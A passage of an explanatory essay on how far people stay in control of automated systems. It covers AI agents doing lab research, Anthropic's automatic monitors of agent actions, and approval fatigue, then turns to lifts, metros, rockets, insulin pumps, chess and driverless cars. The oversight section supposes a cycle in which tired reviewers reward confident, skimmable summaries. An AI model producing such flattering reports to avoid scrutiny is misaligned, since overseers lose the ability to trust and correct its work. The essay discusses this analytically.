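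The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* supports their explanation, reporting that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as the model produces more code. But review can't be the whole explanation. Demirer and colleagues also found more new applications in most of the four marketplaces they studied, with no increase in how much people used new applications during their first three months. Either many of these applications weren't very good, or customers had not found them yet.

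### The laboratories' own figures

The companies that build the agents are among their heaviest users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

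Some of those interventions may not have been necessary, since a researcher can step in just to save time. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that its agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex work. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't give the share of all tasks that agents can finish alone. If agents succeeded at 60 per cent of tasks and had help with half of those, they would have completed 30 per cent of all tasks alone.

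By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days, or 24.8 hours, for every day of human work in its research organisation. This is about the same as one agent per researcher running day and night. The average number of agents running at once per researcher is therefore modest, although some researchers run four or more.

Later that month, Anthropic published a different measure, based on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, "collaborates", the AI system does large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no human is in the loop. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but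 none was at level 5.

Both companies reported on themselves, and outsiders can't yet check either figure. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its results and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Anthropic used internal records such as staff messages. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of AI gave little evidence about risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The new index uses different data, so that criticism doesn't directly apply to it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor important measures.

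### The cost of asking first

Waiting for approval takes up a larger share of a job as agents get faster. The formula for remote arms on the Moon, *T* = *M* + *N* × *D*, also applies to agents. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes of computing (*M*) and stops 30 times for approval (*N*), and the user takes two minutes to notice and answer each request (*D*). The job takes 10 + 30 × 2 = 70 minutes. Approving everything in advance saves an hour, which gives Claude Code's experienced users a strong reason to do it.

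The number of decisions also makes it impractical for people to approve each one. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Spending five seconds on each of a billion decisions would take about 1.4 million hours, or a month of full-time work for about 8,700 people.

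Anthropic passes every action an agent attempts through an automatic monitor before it takes effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person. That person can examine each case properly, but won't see a mistake that the automatic systems missed.

Where approval steps remain, they may achieve less than they seem to. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that repeated requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users keep clicking but stop paying close attention. Users of older automated systems became complacent in a similar way. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

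Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could make later models harder to supervise. If a company trains its models on users' approvals, tired users may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next model would then produce more of them, and users would check even less. The risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues argue from other research and don't show that this cycle has happened.

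Developers restricted or paused some of their most capable agents after security incidents in 2026. But companies that keep using agents have to decide which human checks are worth the delay. Judging by Anthropic's customer data, they don't always choose well. Humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent of those on highly complex tasks.

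Mitchell and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval before consequential actions and letting people review other related changes together. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. This would measure *c*, the share of mistakes a person corrects, which few organisations know for their own staff.

Requiring approval only for consequential actions could greatly reduce the number of requests. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude also made these classifications, without seeing everything the customers' systems did. A reversible action can still cause harm before anyone reverses it, so a company would have to require approval for some of those actions too, which would mean more interruptions.

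## Systems from which the operator left and did not return

It is too early to know whether people will keep approving AI agents' actions, but operators left some older machines long ago. Nearly every passenger lift once had an operator in the car, and very few do now. Cases like this are a harder test of Mindell's claim than his own examples, which come mostly from fields where people stayed.

### Passenger lifts

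In the popular account, which Henn (2015) reported for NPR, engineers invented the automatic lift around 1900, but the public took more than 50 years to feel comfortable with it. According to Gizmodo, a turning point came in 1945, when New York's lift operators went on strike and kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, after which automatic lifts replaced the operators.

Early automatic lifts could do only part of the operator's job. An operator stopped the car level with the floor, worked the doors, and decided which calls to skip when the car was full. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes an 1891 design that took a passenger to any floor at the press of a button. But whenever someone was inside, a switch under the floor disabled the call buttons on the landings, so the lift served one person or group at a time.

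That was good enough for a private house but not for an office block. If 120 people arrived separately for work and each needed a one-minute trip, the last would wait two hours. An operator who carried 12 people at a time, on trips of two and a half minutes, would move them all in 25 minutes.

In the mid-1920s, the lift maker Otis introduced lifts that registered every call and stopped in turn for everyone going the same way (Gray, 2023, *The History of Operatorless Elevators*). Passengers still had to open and close the doors themselves in the version without an operator, and busy buildings seldom used it. Another type of lift had an operator during rush hours and push buttons for the rest of the day. Owners had reason to do without operators where they could, because running two lifts day and night took four operators, at about $4,000 a year.

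Nichols, in *The Evolution of Elevators*, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. Passengers had been working simpler lifts for decades, so Nichols, an Otis engineer, presumably means the first modern one. Busy buildings therefore had no suitable operatorless lift for most of those 50 years. The strike may have made owners keener to replace their operators, but it happened five years before the Dallas lift, so it doesn't explain how they were able to.

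Distrust caused some delay in removing lift operators in the 1950s. Owners would keep operators in their new automatic lifts until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons, according to a 1954 New Yorker article quoted in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. Manufacturers added recorded voices to guide nervous passengers.

Some engineers had doubts too. Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, thought lifts without operators were impractical in busy offices. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes the alternative he patented in 1952, in which an operator on the ground floor would watch the cars by closed-circuit television, ask passengers where they were going and press the buttons for them. Most lifts went straight from having an operator in the car to having none.

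Lift passengers still choose the floor, technicians maintain the machinery, and anyone trapped can call for help. Whoever answers the emergency phone arranges a rescue from a broken lift but doesn't help control a working one. A strict definition of full autonomy would still count this as having somebody on call, but by the same standard a car with breakdown cover could never be autonomous.

A few attendants remain for other reasons. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* reports protests against a plan to reassign two dozen lift operators from five of New York's deepest subway stations. In a 1953 newspaper clipping collected by Pessimists Archive, a union president argued that operators protected passengers from assault and robbery, a job that push buttons did not take over.

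### Driverless metros

Unattended metro lines run without drivers. The signalling system tracks every train and calculates how far each can safely go, while computers drive the trains and work the doors. Many stations have platform doors to keep people off the track. According to Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros*, staff in a control centre or the system itself deal with emergencies.

Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports that automated lines totalled 1,686 kilometres in 2023, about 9 per cent of the world's metros. Railway PRO's *Study* now puts the total at over 2,300 kilometres. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* (2015) analysed 23 lines and estimated that unattended running could cut staff numbers by 30 to 70 per cent.

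Metro companies that automate their trains don't always cut all the staff they could. UITP (2021), the international public transport association, recommends moving staff from the cab to the passenger areas, where they can help people. Community of Metros, a group that compares metro systems, found that some lines able to run unattended still had an attendant on every train, for instance to provide customer service. Anyone judging those lines by the number of staff on board would underestimate how automated they are.

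A stopped train is usually safe, but passengers may not stay in it. UITP has collected its members' experience of "spontaneous evacuations", in which people leave an unattended train without staff to help them. They may then walk beside a live rail, so the control centre has to stop other trains and perhaps cut the power.

Drivers have also come back after accidents. Yokohama's Seaside Line had run unattended for 25 years when, in June 2019, a train left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers after 24 metres. Ishida and Yamamoto (2022), in *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, traced the cause to a broken wire. One wire carried the signal for the motors to run towards one end of the line, and a second carried the signal for the other direction. If neither carried a voltage, the motors kept their previous direction. Because the wire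 for the return journey had failed, the train kept going in the direction in which it had arrived, towards the buffers.

The motor control followed the design of earlier trains with drivers. A driver would probably have noticed the mistake within a few metres, but the control-centre staff did not. According to a report carried by Myanmar Digital News, three people were monitoring the line and learned of the problem only when the collision triggered an emergency stop. The collision injured fourteen passengers.

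The line reopened three days later with drivers on board (The Japan Times, 2019). The drivers stayed for three months, until engineers had corrected the fault and driverless running resumed at the end of August.

Metro trains in Washington, DC, ran automatically with an operator in the cab until a collision in 2009 killed nine people and the agency switched to manual driving. Progressive Railroading's *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines* (2025) notes that investigators later cleared the automatic driving system of causing the crash. The fault was in the equipment that should have detected a stopped train. Even so, the network did not fully return to automatic driving until June 2025, 16 years after the crash. WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025) says that operators still take over in bad weather and around track work.

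Washington and Yokohama probably differed partly because returning to manual driving was easier in Washington, which already had an operator in every cab. Yokohama had to find drivers for trains designed to run without them, and at first could run only about 60 per cent of its usual service.

### Rockets that decide when to destroy themselves

A rocket that goes off course could hit a town, so launch sites need a way to destroy it in flight. Traditionally, a safety officer watched the rocket's track on a screen and, if the rocket strayed too far, sent a radio command to detonate explosives on board. Other staff ran the radars and transmitters the officer relied on.

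An autonomous flight-termination system on board the rocket determines whether to end the flight. It measures position and velocity using satellite navigation and sensors that detect acceleration and rotation, and continually calculates where the rocket would fall if its engines stopped at that moment. If this impact point crosses a boundary stored before launch, the system shuts down the engines or fires the explosives. It can also do so if the rocket fails to pass a set point in time or if good tracking data are missing for too long.

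The impact point can move very fast. Suppose a rocket is flying level at a height of 60 kilometres and a speed of 2,000 metres per second. If its engines stopped, it would fall for √(2 × 60,000/9.8), or about 111 seconds, and land 222 kilometres ahead, ignoring the air and the Earth's curve. If it is accelerating at 20 metres per second every second, the impact point moves forward by 2,000 + 20 × 111 metres each second, or about 4.2 kilometres. If an officer took three seconds to decide, it would move nearly 13 kilometres in that time.

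SpaceX first relied on an autonomous flight safety system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. On earlier flights the unit had run alongside the human-controlled system without the power to act, so engineers could compare its decisions with what happened at no extra risk. After the change, the job no longer required a safety officer or the staff behind the radio command. Analysts still set the boundaries beforehand, and officials still approve them and can stop the countdown, but nobody can overrule the unit once the rocket is flying.

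Flight termination can still fail without an officer. When SpaceX's Starship went out of control in April 2023, its onboard system fired the explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The charges were too weak, and an officer on the ground would have had to use the same ones.

### Boosters that land without a pilot

The Falcon 9's first stage, or booster, separates a few minutes after launch and flies back to a landing pad or a ship. Its computer steers with small fins, relights the engine and repeatedly recalculates a path to the target. Near the end, the booster is so light that even one engine at low power would push it back up, so it can't hover while someone decides what to do. It has to reach zero speed just as it reaches the ground.

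No remote pilot could reliably time a booster's landing burn by eye. Suppose the booster is falling at 250 metres per second and its engine slows it by 10 metres per second every second. It needs 250²/(2 × 10) = 3,125 metres to stop. If the engine ignites half a second late, the booster is 125 metres lower and hits the ground at √(250² − 2 × 10 × 3,000) = 50 metres per second, unless the computer can increase the thrust.

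After several failures, SpaceX landed its first booster in December 2015, and by the end of 2025 it had landed more than 500. Its engineers could learn from crashes because nobody was on board and boosters had previously been discarded after launch. NASA could not test the Shuttle's automatic landing this way, although the Soviet shuttle Buran had landed itself without a crew in 1988.

The booster also has a substitute for a safe stop. It aims for water at first and moves its target to the pad only late in the descent. When a steering fin jammed in December 2018, the booster came down in the sea off Florida, away from people.

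Nobody had ever piloted a returning Falcon booster, so it isn't quite a case of operators leaving. It is better evidence against the idea that a new machine always acquires an operator once it goes into service.

### Insulin pumps that still need to know about lunch

People with type 1 diabetes can't make enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin system measures glucose every few minutes with a sensor under the skin, and a program adjusts the dose that a pump delivers. This works well overnight, when glucose changes slowly. At mealtimes, most systems need the user to announce the meal, usually by entering how much carbohydrate it contains.

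The delay comes from the insulin. Glucose can start to rise within about 15 minutes of eating, while insulin injected under the skin typically takes an hour or more to reach full effect and keeps working for several hours. A program that waits for the rise will respond too late. If it gives a large dose to catch up, the insulin may still be working after the body has absorbed the meal, and glucose can fall dangerously low. The user can prevent this by telling the program that a meal is about to start, which the sensor can't measure.

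Researchers at Cambridge tested a system without meal announcements in two trials published in 2023, each with 26 adults. Participants with type 1 diabetes spent 50 per cent of the time within the target glucose range with the system, against 36 per cent with an ordinary pump and a glucose sensor. Participants with type 2 diabetes, in which the body usually still makes some insulin, spent 66 per cent of the time in range with the system and 32 per cent with their usual treatment.

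The type 1 participants had poor glucose control to begin with. Users who reliably announce their meals often spend around 70 per cent of the time in the target glucose range. Removing this task would probably make many of them worse off, though it helps people who often forget. Several manufacturers are developing pumps that need no announcements, but better software may not be enough without faster insulin. With the iLet, a pump already on sale, users enter only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller.

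### The chess partner who became a burden

In chess, human partners remained useful for years after computers had become the stronger players. Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997 and a year later played an exhibition match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs. They beat teams that included grandmasters, and Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at managing their computers. Kevin Kelly reports in *The Inevitable* that in a similar event in 2014, mixed teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42.

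Programs have improved a great deal since then. Chess ratings predict a player's average score per game (1 for a win, ½ for a draw) as

1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where *d* is how far the opponent's rating is above the player's. The strongest programs have ratings about 700 points above the best anyone has achieved, which gives a human champion a predicted score of less than 2 per cent. The rating lists for people and programs aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is huge.

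A partner that much weaker will usually be wrong to overrule the program, because the program makes very few mistakes and most changes to its moves would make them worse. Top correspondence players, who may use programs and have days to think, now draw nearly all their games, so their own judgement rarely changes a result. People still play ordinary chess because they enjoy it, and tournaments ban computer help to protect that enjoyment.

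### Conditions that recur

Five conditions appear repeatedly in these cases, but each has exceptions.

| Condition | Where it helped people leave | Where it fails to predict the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Limited operating conditions | Lifts stay in a shaft and metros on closed track | London's Victoria line has driven its trains automatically since 1968, with an operator in every cab |
| A safe stop | A lift can halt and wait for a technician | A falling booster can't stop, yet it lands without a pilot |
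| Decisions too fast for people | Flight termination | Uber left emergency braking to its test driver |
| Many comparable trials | Chess and booster landings | Airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s and still carry two pilots |
| Clear responsibility | A building's owner answers for its lifts | Airlines are liable for injured passengers, but the law still requires two pilots |

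The exceptions suggest that whether an operator can leave may depend on what else the operator does. A lift operator had little to do once the doors and stops were automatic, apart from offering some protection and company. An airline pilot also deals with storms, sick passengers and failed equipment, so even a perfect automatic landing leaves most of the job. The Victoria line's operators close the doors and look after passengers if a train stops in a tunnel. Metro companies can give that work to other people, but UITP warns that converting an existing line is a much less obvious choice than automating a new one.

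How soon an operator can leave also depends on who is harmed when a trial fails. SpaceX could risk boosters that it would otherwise have thrown away, but an airline can't test single-pilot flights by accepting a few crashes. The operator could therefore leave one machine decades before another with equally good software.

### Mindell's forecast about cars

In 2015, Mindell predicted that the fully driverless car Google was developing would not be the most successful kind. MIT News reported that he thought such a car would have to identify every nearby object correctly, have perfectly updated maps and avoid all software glitches. He also said people were not comfortable giving up control of driving to a "big, opaque corporation".

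Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has shown much of this to be wrong. Its hundreds of thousands of paid trips a week show that many people will accept a car without a driver, even if others won't. Its cars run on ordinary city streets, well beyond the niches where Mindell expected them, such as campuses and military bases. He also told IEEE Spectrum that there was "no evidence that taking human judgment out of the loop" would make driving safer. There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do, although remote staff are still available to help the cars.

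As those staff show, he was right about the broader point that software would meet situations its designers had not foreseen and would need human help. But he thought the driver should provide that help, and on most days a few dozen people in distant offices were enough for thousands of cars. The software didn't have to be perfect because it could stop and request help, provided it detected that it needed it.

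Whether the forecast has failed depends on what "most successful" means. Measured by number of cars, the arrangement Mindell preferred is still far ahead, because many millions of cars have driver-assistance features that leave a person in charge, while Waymo has a few thousand cars. He gave no date, so a defender could make this argument for a long time. His clearer prediction, that driverless cars would remain confined to niches, was wrong.

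### How lists of cases mislead

A list like Mindell's, in which people kept a role every time, can be accurate and still mislead readers about how often operators return. Suppose operators return in 60 of 100 systems, and a historian hears about half of those but only one in 20 of the systems that people quietly left. The historian's list would contain 30 returns and two departures, so 94 per cent of its examples would be returns. If operators returned in only 20 of the 100 systems, the list would contain ten returns and four departures, and returns would still make up 71 per cent of it.

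Lifts, rockets and chess are no fairer a sample, since they are well known precisely because people left. A better approach would follow every system of a certain kind. The economist James Bessen did something similar with jobs. He looked at the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and, according to Charter, found only one, lift operator, whose disappearance by 2010 could be "largely attributed to automation".

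An occupation can survive after most of its work has gone, so this evidence may support Mindell less strongly than it seems to. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) examines AT&T, which adopted mechanical switching in over half of the US telephone network between 1920 and 1940. The switches eliminated most operators' jobs on those exchanges. Some operators continued to handle unusual calls, so the occupation stayed in the census even though callers could dial most numbers themselves. Quartz reports that Bessen himself distinguishes between automating part of an occupation and automating all of it.

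### A stage or a permanent feature

It is hard to tell from recent cases whether human help is temporary, because the transition to unattended operation can take decades, as it did with lifts. In 1940, half a century after push-button lifts appeared, operators still worked in every large office building and could have seemed permanent, but nearly all had gone within a few decades. Unattended metros have spread more slowly, and after about 40 years they still make up a small share of the world's network.

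Some human roles seem likely to last much longer than others. People will presumably go on choosing a lift's floor and setting a rocket's safety boundaries, because these choices express what they want or will accept. But they may no longer need to announce meals to an insulin pump if a faster insulin is developed.

People also tend to use better machines for harder jobs. By 2024, landing a Falcon booster was routine, and SpaceX began trying to catch Starship's much larger booster with two mechanical arms on the launch tower. For the first attempt, that October, the flight director had to send a command approving the catch, or the booster would have come down in the sea. The next month, automatic checks detected a problem with the tower and triggered an abort of the catch.

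These cases can support both sides of the dispute. A fixed task, such as landing a Falcon booster or moving a lift between floors, can eventually need no human help. But a company that has automated one task often starts on another where it trusts the automation less, and puts a person back in charge. Human control therefore tends to look like a temporary stage to someone who follows a single task, but anyone who follows the newest machines will keep finding operators.
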